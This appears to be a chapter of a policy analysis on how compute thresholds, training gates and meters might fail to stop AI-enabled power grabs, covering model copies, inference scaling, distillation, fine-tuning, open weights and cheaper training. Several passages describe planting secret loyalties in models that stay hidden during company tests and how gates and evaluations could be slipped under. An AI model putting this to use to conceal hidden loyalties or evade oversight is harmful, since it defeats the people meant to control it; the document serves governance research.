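Anthropic has met this limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code and wants the world to have an AI pause button* reports that human review of code is now the company's bottleneck. The problem would be worse for a conspiracy, because it could not safely recruit many reviewers. If each copy needed fifteen minutes of a person's attention a day, 10,000 copies would require more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts. The plotters could have AI systems check one another, as Anthropic largely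 does, but they would then have to trust work that no person had checked.

This limit is loosening as models become able to work alone for longer, because one person can direct more copies when each needs help less often. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR's tests can measure.

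People have tried hardest to estimate the value of extra AI labour in the field of AI research, and their estimates differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* disputes this, arguing that a fortyfold gain would far more than double progress. It guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Both estimates imply that progress rises much less than in proportion to labour, since research also needs experiments, which use chips and take time.

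Neither estimate measures the effect of adding copies. Extra copies would probably help less than faster workers, because they duplicate each other's efforts and have to combine their results, but it is unclear how much less. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

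Some delays don't depend on labour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes* reports two of Anthropic's examples: more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. In a power grab, similar delays would mainly slow the secret build-up of military force. Copies could design a drone in parallel, but somebody would still have to obtain materials, build factories and test the weapons, which takes time and might attract attention. A coup that used weapons the army already had would avoid most of these steps, and it would not have to wait for an election.

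Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. If a model can't do something, 10,000 copies of it will usually fail in the same way, as GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures at the Zero Energy test suggest. If a model succeeds only occasionally, many attempts can make up for its unreliability, provided that failures have few consequences. A fraudster can fail thousands of times and keep trying, but plotters who failed once to take over a military network might alert its defenders to the whole plan.

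Opponents can run copies as well. If a government, its critics and several companies all have similar models, each side's advantage depends on its share of the available chips. That share is hard to change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while various signs suggest that demand is growing about tenfold. A group could run an overwhelming number of copies only by taking chips away from paying customers, which other people would notice. It could run ten thousand copies without doing so, but that number would not be overwhelming.

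Diminishing returns matter less when the plotters want obedience rather than speed. A president who wants to replace 5,000 officials who might refuse an order needs enough copies to do their work, so it would not matter if the next 5,000 copies added little. On the worked example's assumptions, that would take a few hundred chips at most, and fewer once the copies' longer hours are counted. The harder conditions to meet are that the model can do the job and that the president can put it in the officials' place.

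## Spending more compute on each task

A group that controls a fixed number of chips can run fewer copies of a model than the chips allow and let each copy use more computation on its task. This is called inference scaling, and it often gets better results from the same weights.

### How extra computation improves results

The simplest method is repeated sampling. A model chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If it solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

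chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time would have about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But somebody has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a computer program that either works or fails but hard for a political strategy. Repeated attempts also don't help if the model has no chance of succeeding, and they help less than this calculation suggests if they tend to fail for the same reason.

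Another method is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step can draw on the earlier ones, so the model can split a problem into parts, detect a mistake and try a different approach. According to Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, early language models gained little from this. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, changed that, and OpenAI's o1 marked the turning point in late 2024. Ruiloba Portilla reports that on three tests of science and mathematics, a model without this ability would have needed ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale.

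Search combines the two methods. The model proposes several next steps, estimates which are most promising, explores those further and abandons the others.

A developer might train a model for longer reasoning while staying well below a gate's threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this training as potentially very efficient in its use of both data and compute. It can also take a lot of compute. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on this stage for Grok 4, apparently without much improvement.

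Extra inference can make a small model perform like a larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a new technique that let a four-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3 match OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They add that extra inference can make up for a weaker model only within limits.

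### The argument that thresholds fail

Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that inference scaling could make training-compute thresholds ineffective. He gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, far below the thresholds in American state law. With 10,000 times as much inference, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is above them.

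The numbers come from a rule of thumb that measures inference in terms of pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Ten thousand times as much inference is an increase of four orders of magnitude. At 0.7 orders of pre-training per order of inference, that is equivalent to 2.8 orders of pre-training, which takes the model from 10^24 to nearly 10^27. The 0.7 is a middle value. Earlier research that Ord cites found that ten times as much inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. If that range held over four orders of magnitude, the model could end up anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28.

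Using 10,000 times as much compute on every customer's question would be prohibitively expensive. Ord points out that someone might do this only for a few important tasks, and could then afford 100,000 times as much. This fits a power grab, which may depend on a few difficult problems, such as finding a way into a military network. Ord's own example is someone who steals a model to get help with a chemical or biological weapon and doesn't need to run it at scale.

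Spending far more compute on a few tasks costs little. Ord takes 1,000 tokens as a typical answer length, so 10,000 times as much is 10 million tokens. At the 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token assumed earlier for a much larger model, that is 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take one H100 less than four hours at 30 per cent utilisation. A thousand such tasks would use 4 × 10^21 FLOP, below even the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring a training run. Time may be a tighter limit than money. A single line of reasoning of that length would take more than two days at 50 tokens a second, although parallel attempts would finish much sooner.

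As Ord points out, spending more compute on each task means running fewer copies. The cluster in the earlier example could run 580,000 copies, but only 5,800 at 100 times the compute per task and 58 at 10,000 times. A leader who wants to watch a population or replace a civil service needs the many copies, while plotters who want to solve one hard problem can manage with 58 or even one.

The benefit also depends on the task. Ord expects inference scaling to help most with tasks that have objectively checkable answers, involve many steps, or take people a long time. Hacking fits this description well, but plotters could not risk thousands of attempts on a live military network, so they would need a replica to practise on. Goemans and colleagues mention that governments may have sophisticated private test networks and know of undisclosed software flaws, which would give officers an advantage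 over outsiders. Planning a coup also involves many steps, but it is much harder to check whether a plan would work.

Ord softened his conclusion when he revised the paper in October 2025. In the February version, he warned that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of using compute thresholds. In the October version, he wrote that it "complicates" them but is not necessarily a reason to abandon them, because models trained with large amounts of compute also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. In both versions, he acknowledged that current methods often reach a plateau, beyond which extra compute doesn't help.

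Ord's evidence that plateaus are receding is that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. This compares two different models, so it can't show how much a single model would gain from the same increase.

### How much training extra inference can replace

Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument in August 2026 during a fellowship with MIRI's governance team, whose draft treaty relies on training thresholds. He matched benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. The main analysis covers four tests: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents.

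For each test, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for models grouped by training compute and for models grouped by half-year of release.

In every release period, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and, on most of the tests, could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute still limits what inference can achieve, and that thresholds remain useful.

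He also estimates that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute to reach the same performance. His figures for GPQA imply a smaller increase. To score 70 per cent, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25.

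The difference grows with the gap, as the table shows. Ord's rule of thumb gives almost the same results as Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate, because 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.4.

| Exchange rate | Extra inference to close a tenfold training gap | A hundredfold gap | A thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.2, from the GPQA token counts | 14 times | 210 times | 3,000 times |
| 1.4, as Ruiloba Portilla states it | 25 times | 630 times | 16,000 times |
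| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times | 720 times | 19,000 times |

A developer who trained a model with 10^24 FLOP to stay far below a gate at 10^26 would therefore need roughly 200 to 600 times as many tokens per task to match a model trained at the gate. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, each task would take 200,000 to 600,000, which is affordable even for hundreds of thousands of tasks.

These ratios count tokens, and a token from a small model usually takes fewer FLOP than one from a large model. Under the standard way of scaling training that Ord describes, a model trained with 100 times as much compute has about ten times as many weights, and each of its tokens takes about ten times as much computation. The smaller model would then need only about 20 to 60 times as much computation as the larger one, despite writing hundreds of times as many tokens. In practice, the difference in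 computation per token may be smaller. OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, differ ninefold in training compute, but the larger uses only 1.4 times as many weights on each token.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the smaller model can match the larger one at all. The GPQA ratio describes a tenfold gap at one fairly modest score, and the table assumes that the same rate holds over much larger gaps. If a model's performance levels off at 50 times as much inference, it will never close a gap that requires 200 times as much. Ruiloba Portilla found that in most periods the model that used the most tokens did not get the highest score, so some developers had already passed the point where more tokens helped. A plateau is most likely when the smaller model has to match a frontier model's best performance, which is probably what a plotter would want.

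Larger models may also make better use of extra inference on harder and longer tasks, as Ruiloba Portilla suggests. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much as gpt-oss-20b from each additional token, while on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The evidence comes from only two models at a few settings, but if the suggestion is right, extra inference is least able to replace training on the kind of problem a coup would involve.

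He acknowledges gaps in his analysis. Most of the training figures are estimates, the tests are weighted heavily towards science and mathematics, and there are too few results to show whether the exchange rate is changing. The analysis also doesn't cover sampling many answers and picking the best. This method works well when success is easy to recognise, as it is in much of hacking, so the plateaus he found may come later in hacking than on science exams.

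### Who gains the most

The plateaus protect a gate mainly against people who start from a weak model. They do much less to restrain someone who already has a frontier model that the keyholders approved, because that person starts from the highest scores and can still add inference. An executive wouldn't need 10,000 times as much compute to do better than the public, since customers use the same model on a limited budget.

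Ord notes that OpenAI already charges ten times as much for the version of its models that uses the most inference. A company could keep a still more expensive setting for itself, which would give it exclusive access to a level of ability even if everyone could use the same weights. The company could afford this. If GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the Zero Energy network cost $168, an attack with 100 times the budget would cost about $17,000, though it is unknown whether the extra money would buy a better attack.

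Keyholders could respond by lowering the threshold. Ruiloba Portilla says that thresholds should allow for improvements from inference. If inference can make up for two orders of magnitude of training, a gate meant to control 10^26 FLOP models would have to start at 10^24. The lower threshold would cover many more developers and lose some of the simplicity that makes a high threshold attractive. It would also do nothing about approved models.

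Ord considers two other ways to adapt the rule. The first keeps the 10^26 threshold for most models but sets a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference. The second counts inference towards the threshold. He thinks this would face serious problems, because the present approach regulates dangerous objects, while the new rule would depend on how each user ran the model.

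### Testing models with larger budgets

A developer that tests a model with little inference may miss what the model could do with more. Caparelli Piochi calls this "evaluation staleness" in *The Inference Gap*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. He identifies two related problems. Developers can stay below a training threshold and make up the difference with inference. Outsiders often can't see a model's reasoning, and what they can see may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

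His example of a model below the threshold is DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and matched the reported performance of o1. This shows that a model can fall outside the EU's automatic classification and still compete with leading models. It is weaker evidence that inference replaced training, because R1 and o1 are both reasoning models that use extra inference, and better training methods may explain part of the result.

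Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call to a model, test the model for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep records of its reasoning in high-risk uses. None of this requires a research breakthrough, but a limit on each call would not limit the compute used on a whole task, since he says one agent may make hundreds of calls. He would check the declarations against the specifications and logs of the developer's public service, but those would not show what the developer's executives ran internally.

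The EU has already adopted part of this idea. Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to consider the compute available at inference when they assess risk. They may use inference compute as one trigger for further tests, and they must give evaluators enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. Their tests must also draw out at least as much of the model's ability as likely misusers could. The code is voluntary, and its drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to have duties under this chapter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

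That standard is hard to apply to a power grab. A tester can estimate a criminal gang's budget, but a misuser who heads the company could use every chip it has. The code also names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power appears only in a longer list of examples for companies to consider.

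Current tests use far less inference than a determined plotter might. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with the code. It records adjustments such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in tests on weapons of mass destruction, scores based on whether the model succeeds at least once in five attempts. Five attempts use far less compute than a budget of 10,000 times the normal amount would allow.

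Goemans and colleagues think a model's maximum capability is becoming too difficult to measure, and that developers should ask what someone could get from the model with a given amount of resources and time. Keyholders could ask the same question when they consider a training run, though they would have no finished model to test.

### Using the extra compute to train a successor

A plateau limits what a given set of weights can do, and a developer can get past it by changing the weights. In iterated distillation, the developer lets a model spend a lot of inference on each problem, then trains a new model to give the same answers without the extra inference. The new model starts from a higher level, so extra inference can take it higher still. The developer then repeats the cycle.

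Google DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The model guided a search through possible moves, and the search chose better moves than the model could pick alone. DeepMind then trained the model further to predict the search's choices. After 72 hours of training, the program won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its rating reached 5,185, while the best human players had ratings in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final model still had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional.

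Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most of the work involved in a coup. Ord writes that for language models the method might plateau quickly, need ever larger models or take too long for each cycle. In October he added that no company had yet been seen to use it successfully on them. Ruiloba Portilla thinks conditions increasingly favour the method, because developers are building models that are cheap to run and the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen about 73-fold a year. He could not tell from public data whether anyone was using it.

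A training gate might count very little of this computation. Suppose a company wants to train its model on ten billion tokens of excellent answers, and the model writes 100 tokens for each one the company keeps. At 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the writing takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as writing one, so training on the ten billion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 3 per cent of the total. The MIRI draft would ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, so it would ban this cycle only if the limit also covered the writing. Both figures are far below 10^26 FLOP.

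How keyholders added up computation would matter more than how much each cycle used. If they counted all computation since the model's original training began, a model that had already passed 10^26 FLOP would need a new licence for every update, including each cycle of distillation. The receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose could support such a rule for updates to the same weights. They would help less if the company trained a new model from scratch on text that an older one had written. The text would arrive as ordinary data, perhaps months after the older model wrote it, and the keyholders would need a way to establish where it came from.

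Although the EU's training total includes this inference, Ord points out that oversight under the AI Act begins only when a company puts the model on the market. Ansari cites legal research by Matteo Pistillo arguing that the Act also covers systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but it is unclear how those duties would apply to inference. On Ord's reading, a company could improve a model through many cycles without anyone outside knowing how capable it had become. A gate that counted all the computation would do better than the law, because keyholders would hear about each cycle before it happened. If the gate counted only large new runs, they would have approved only the original model.

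## Fine-tuning, open weights and cheaper training

Distillation and ordinary fine-tuning change a model's weights after the keyholders have approved it. Someone without an approved model can start from published weights instead. Better training methods also reduce the computation needed to train a new model, so a capability that once required a licensed training run may later be achievable with one below the threshold.

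### How much computation fine-tuning takes

Heim and Koessler's estimate that fine-tuning takes 1 per cent of the original run's compute is near the top of the usual range. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), citing research from 2023, say in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, these shares are 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning in about a week.

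Leading developers now spend far more on the later stages of training, as Ord's estimate for Grok 4 suggests. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how a developer should divide a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. They trained small language models on records of human games and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 per cent to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so these percentages may not apply to them.

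The chess models also improved faster under reinforcement learning if they had more pre-training. If this holds for larger models, people who already have a strong model will gain more from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to solve a puzzle at the first attempt, but the larger ones were hardly more likely to solve it at least once in sixteen attempts. Someone who can make many attempts at a task would therefore gain less from this kind of training.

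Even a large fine-tune costs far less than a frontier run. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, a news and legal information company, retrained Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The final run took three weeks on at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips and cost less than $450,000 in chip time. That is about 0.6 per cent of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff and earlier experiments, but most of this went on reusable methods and software.

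Chen and colleagues claim that the retraining made up for as much as seven months of progress at the leading companies. They chose the tests, many of which cover the company's own fields of law, tax and journalism. The model's score rose from 70.6 to 85.7 per cent on a test of legal work by AI agents, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. A group that wanted a model better at hacking would need different training data, and the results don't show how much it could improve the model on the same budget.

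### Changing whom a model obeys

Fine-tuning matters for power grabs mainly because it shapes which instructions a model follows, what it refuses and whose wishes take priority. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers usually alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the model meets their specifications. Staff may therefore change the weights many times before a release, so one more round would not look unusual.

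Fine-tuning can take very little computation. Suppose a company writes 100,000 examples of good behaviour, each 1,000 tokens long, and trains its model on them three times. If training on a token takes 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP, three times the figure for generating one in the earlier example, the whole job takes 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 30 per cent utilisation would finish it in less than a day.

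It is unclear whether so little data could make a model dependably loyal to one person, because a coup would test that loyalty in situations the examples did not cover. Changing a model's general outlook seems easier. Chen and colleagues also report results for Snowdon, a version of Qwen3.5 that the Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London laboratory retrained to have different values. Its average score across all the tests rose only from 73.0 to 73.6 per cent, but its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3. The laboratory wanted a more neutral model, but a government could presumably use similar training to make a model favour its own positions.

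A model can also lose its safeguards in the process. Snowdon's score on adversarial tests, in which evaluators try to provoke unsafe behaviour, fell from 95.9 to 78.8 per cent. The team's main model, Thomson, scored 93.4, so a developer who cares about safeguards can keep most of them, but someone who wanted an obedient tool would have less reason to try.

A leader who openly orders a ministry's AI system to obey him needs to do nothing further. A secret loyalty must also stay hidden during the company's tests and survive any fine-tuning by the customer. An army that adapted the model to its own work might weaken the loyalty without knowing it was there.

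The size of a fine-tuning run, like that of a frontier run, would not reveal whether the model was being trained to be loyal to a particular person or group. Training a model to obey one executive could take the same chips and the same number of hours as training it to obey the law. The difference is in the data, so the keyholders would need to check the people who choose it.

### Rules for modified models

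*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the limits in eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. MIRI's draft treaty, which limits further training to 10^23 FLOP, is the only one with a fixed ban on such training. Another would regulate it without a ban.

The MIRI draft could not take the old models out of circulation, but this limit would stop people from making them much more capable. No one could keep more than sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, and sixteen would need about ten weeks to reach 10^23 FLOP.

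The draft counts fine-tuning as training, so its approval rule for runs above 10^22 FLOP would cover it too. Developers would have to hand over all the training code and give inspectors from the United States and China access to all the data, and the inspectors would have to approve the run in writing before it began. This is a better defence against planted loyalties than simply counting operations. But at 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, 10^22 FLOP corresponds to about 8 billion tokens, so the inspectors would need software to search the data. The three-pass example above uses less than a twenty-fifth of the threshold and would need no approval.

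The European Union's rule instead determines who is legally responsible for a modified model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it in the worked example would require training on 28 trillion tokens, more than the 18 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5.

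The European Commission expects few modifications to pass this threshold at present. Its *General FAQ* explains that the threshold is high so that most people who fine-tune a model take on no new duties. Those who pass it have to document only their own changes and data, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, they also take on the heavier duties for such models. The guidelines are not legally binding.

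The rule doesn't apply to a company that modifies its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as work on the same model, however much fine-tuning that involves. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a lower line for the American executive order that was then in force. They wanted fine-tuning to count towards the training total once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original compute. The figure comes from a published scaling law, in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. They judged that a 2 per cent drop in error was the smallest improvement that researchers could reliably detect, so the extra training has to multiply total compute by:

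0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they rounded up. They rejected counting every fine-tune because there are too many. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

The table compares a typical fine-tune with these three lines.

| Original training run | Fine-tune using 1% of it | MIRI's 10^23 limit as a share of the original | EU line (one third) | Pistillo and Villalobos's line (15%) |
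|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 | 10% | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 | 1% | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 | 0.1% | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Only MIRI's limit could cover a fine-tune that uses 1 per cent of the original model's training compute. It is strictest for the largest models, which someone plotting to seize power would most want to modify. The other two thresholds rise with the size of the original model.

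The Thomson project shows how differently these rules can treat the same run. If a B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, 368 of them could perform at most about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in three weeks. Even at a tenth of that speed, the run would exceed MIRI's limit. The EU guidelines set a fallback threshold for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute. It is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The Thomson run would stay below the higher threshold and almost certainly exceed the lower one.

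All of these numbers are meant to identify changes in ability, but a model may acquire an unusual loyalty without any change in ability. In a study for the Commission's research centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) argue that no objective point marks when a modified model becomes a new one. They suggest testing how far its behaviour differs from the original's, with compute as a cheaper but less direct measure. They doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model. A legal article, *The regulation of fine-tuning*, also proposes a hybrid test for when a modification is substantial.

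Directly comparing answers would easily reveal a change like the one in Snowdon's political neutrality, but it would probably miss a loyalty that appeared only when a particular person gave a particular kind of order, unless the testers thought to test for it.

### Weights that anyone can download

People outside the leading companies can fine-tune open-weight models, and how useful this is depends on how far those models lag behind closed ones. Chen and colleagues judged Qwen3.5-397B broadly comparable to the best closed models of November 2025. They began experimenting with it at least three months before they published in August 2026, so its weights must have been available by about May 2026, within about six months of those closed models.

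On their tests, the gap was smaller by the summer. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, averaged 77.2 per cent. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, released the same month, scored 75.7, and its stronger Opus 4.8 scored 79.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the best coding score in the comparison.

These averages probably understate the lag that matters for a power grab. The comparison leaves out Claude Mythos Preview and the OpenAI models that solved the Zero Energy hacking test. Measuring the lag from public release also leaves out the months of internal use before it. The MIRI draft estimates that if American developers stopped work, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. This evidence suggests a lag of a few months behind the best public models and somewhat longer behind the best private ones, but none of it measures hacking ability separately.

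Keyholders can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, but running the weights takes chips, which keyholders may still be able to meter. The MIRI draft would require every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents to operate in a declared facility, where inspectors could confirm that the cluster was running old models or doing other permitted work.

Sixteen H100s have a combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, they could run about 230 copies of a large model at once. Ten thousand copies would need more than forty such clusters. The copies would not have to exchange results, so an owner could spread them over many small sites. The draft forbids breaking up clusters to avoid monitoring, but inspectors would still have to find the smaller clusters.

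In one respect, open weights also make a power grab harder, because nobody has exclusive access to a model that anyone can download. Opposition parties, courts, newspapers and small countries could all use a model close to the best. They could check a government's claims, answer its propaganda and repair flaws in their own software before an attacker used them. Chen and colleagues argue that having so few frontier developers creates an imbalance of power between developers and users, which institutions can reduce by retraining open models for themselves. A gate that led developers to stop publishing weights might therefore increase the advantage of whoever controlled the closed models.

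This protection depends on chips as well as weights. A newspaper with the same model as the government, but a thousandth of the computing power, could not match the government's surveillance or propaganda output. It could still use the model for legal analysis or to find out how a fraud worked, because those tasks need only a few good answers. The protection is also weak in a crisis that lasts days, when a rival who will get an equally capable model in six months cannot help. It works best against slow efforts such as democratic backsliding, in which a leader needs to stay ahead of opponents for years.

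Open weights could also spread a secret loyalty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people who build on an open model have no control over the data its developer used. If the developer had planted a loyalty, every adapted version of the model might inherit it. Outsiders can examine published weights for as long as they like, which they can't do with a closed model, but nobody has a reliable way to prove that a hidden loyalty is absent.

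### Thresholds that go out of date

If better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of g every year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

years = 1 ÷ log10(g)

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. This figure is uncertain, and progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. The table shows how long it would take, at different rates of progress, for a capability that first needed 10^26 FLOP to be reachable with less.

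| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Threefold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A fixed gate at 10^26 FLOP would still cover the largest runs, but the models that developers could train just below it would improve every year. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of that size in two years would do as well as one of 9 × 10^26 FLOP using current methods. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would match one of 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

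Outsiders would gain less from this than the table suggests. If open models are only about six months behind, a group that wants last year's best abilities can download them long before it could afford to train its own. Cheaper training matters more to someone who wants a model nobody else has, or if governments have stopped developers from publishing weights.

Developers can also save compute by reusing models they already have. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, equivalent to roughly two years of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate. They suggest that regulators allow for a saving of this size when applying a threshold to a distilled model. They also estimate that enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it saves 20 to 76 per cent.

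Keyholders could respond by lowering the threshold, as with inference scaling, but each cut would bring in more developers. Pistillo and Villalobos report that, at the end of 2024, no known model had used more than 10^26 FLOP and about 20 had used more than 10^25. The MIRI draft's count of 50 to 100 models above 10^24 dates from about six months later. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million and a run of 10^24 about $700,000, which many universities and small companies could afford. At the threefold rate, a tenfold cut would restore the gate's original reach for only about two years.

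Somebody also has to be able to change the threshold quickly. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold through supplementary legislation. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. If a gate had several keyholders, one of them might likewise block a change because its national champion benefited from the old threshold.

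The MIRI draft also tries to slow the progress that makes thresholds obsolete. It would restrict research into better algorithms, and any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Monitoring these medium-sized runs would show the authorities how fast methods were improving. These measures would make the threshold last longer, but they would extend regulation from chips to what scientists may study.

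Without such controls, keyholders would have to set the threshold based on the training methods they knew about. A company that used AI to speed up its own research might find ways to train with much less compute and keep them secret. It could then use less than 10^26 FLOP to train a model as good as the frontier models its rivals needed a licence to train.

### Which actors gain from each route

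The executives of a frontier company gain most from fine-tuning. They have the strongest weights and the staff, and their company trains models so routinely that further training attracts no attention. The EU's rule on modified models does not apply to them. A secret improvement in training methods would also help them more than anyone else, because they have the chips to use it. Open weights hurt them, since every good public model reduces the value of the one they control.

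A head of state gains most from combining open weights with fine-tuning. One obstacle to an executive coup is that an AI company, or some of its staff, might refuse to supply an obedient model, but a government that started from published weights would not need their cooperation. The technical team behind Thomson had no more than three dozen people. Most governments could assemble that many, although a less experienced team might take longer or get a worse result. The model would be somewhat behind the frontier, which matters little if the aim is to replace officials who might disobey. The government would still have to trust the team, any member of which could reveal or sabotage the project.

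Terrorist groups and other outsiders benefit mainly from open weights. They can adapt a downloaded model with modest fine-tuning and run it on hardware that no proposed rule would monitor. They would still lack access to armies and ministries, so a destructive attack is a likelier danger from them than a seizure of power.

Foreign states with their own data centres benefit when training needs less compute, particularly if export controls limit how many chips they can buy. At the rates above, a state that could use 10^25 FLOP for a training run but not 10^26 would be only a year or two behind. Lowering the threshold would restrict its rivals but not the state itself, unless it had joined the agreement.

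## How a meter could identify large deployments

Most of the routes described so far consist of inference or small training runs, which a training gate does not restrict. Keyholders would also need a rule about deployments, for example that nobody may run more than 10,000 copies of a frontier model without approval. They could apply it only if they knew how much computing someone was doing, on which model, and who was in control. They would also have to know what the computing was for, unless they wanted to examine every large business that uses AI. Measurements on chips can help show how much computing is being done and, with new hardware, could identify the model. Keyholders could learn little from them about who was in control, and almost nothing about the purpose.

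### How much computing, and on which model

A company that sells access to its own model already knows which model is being used and how much, because it counts tokens to bill its customers. Keyholders would still need a separate meter because the company might misreport its figures, or its own executives might be the people running the copies.

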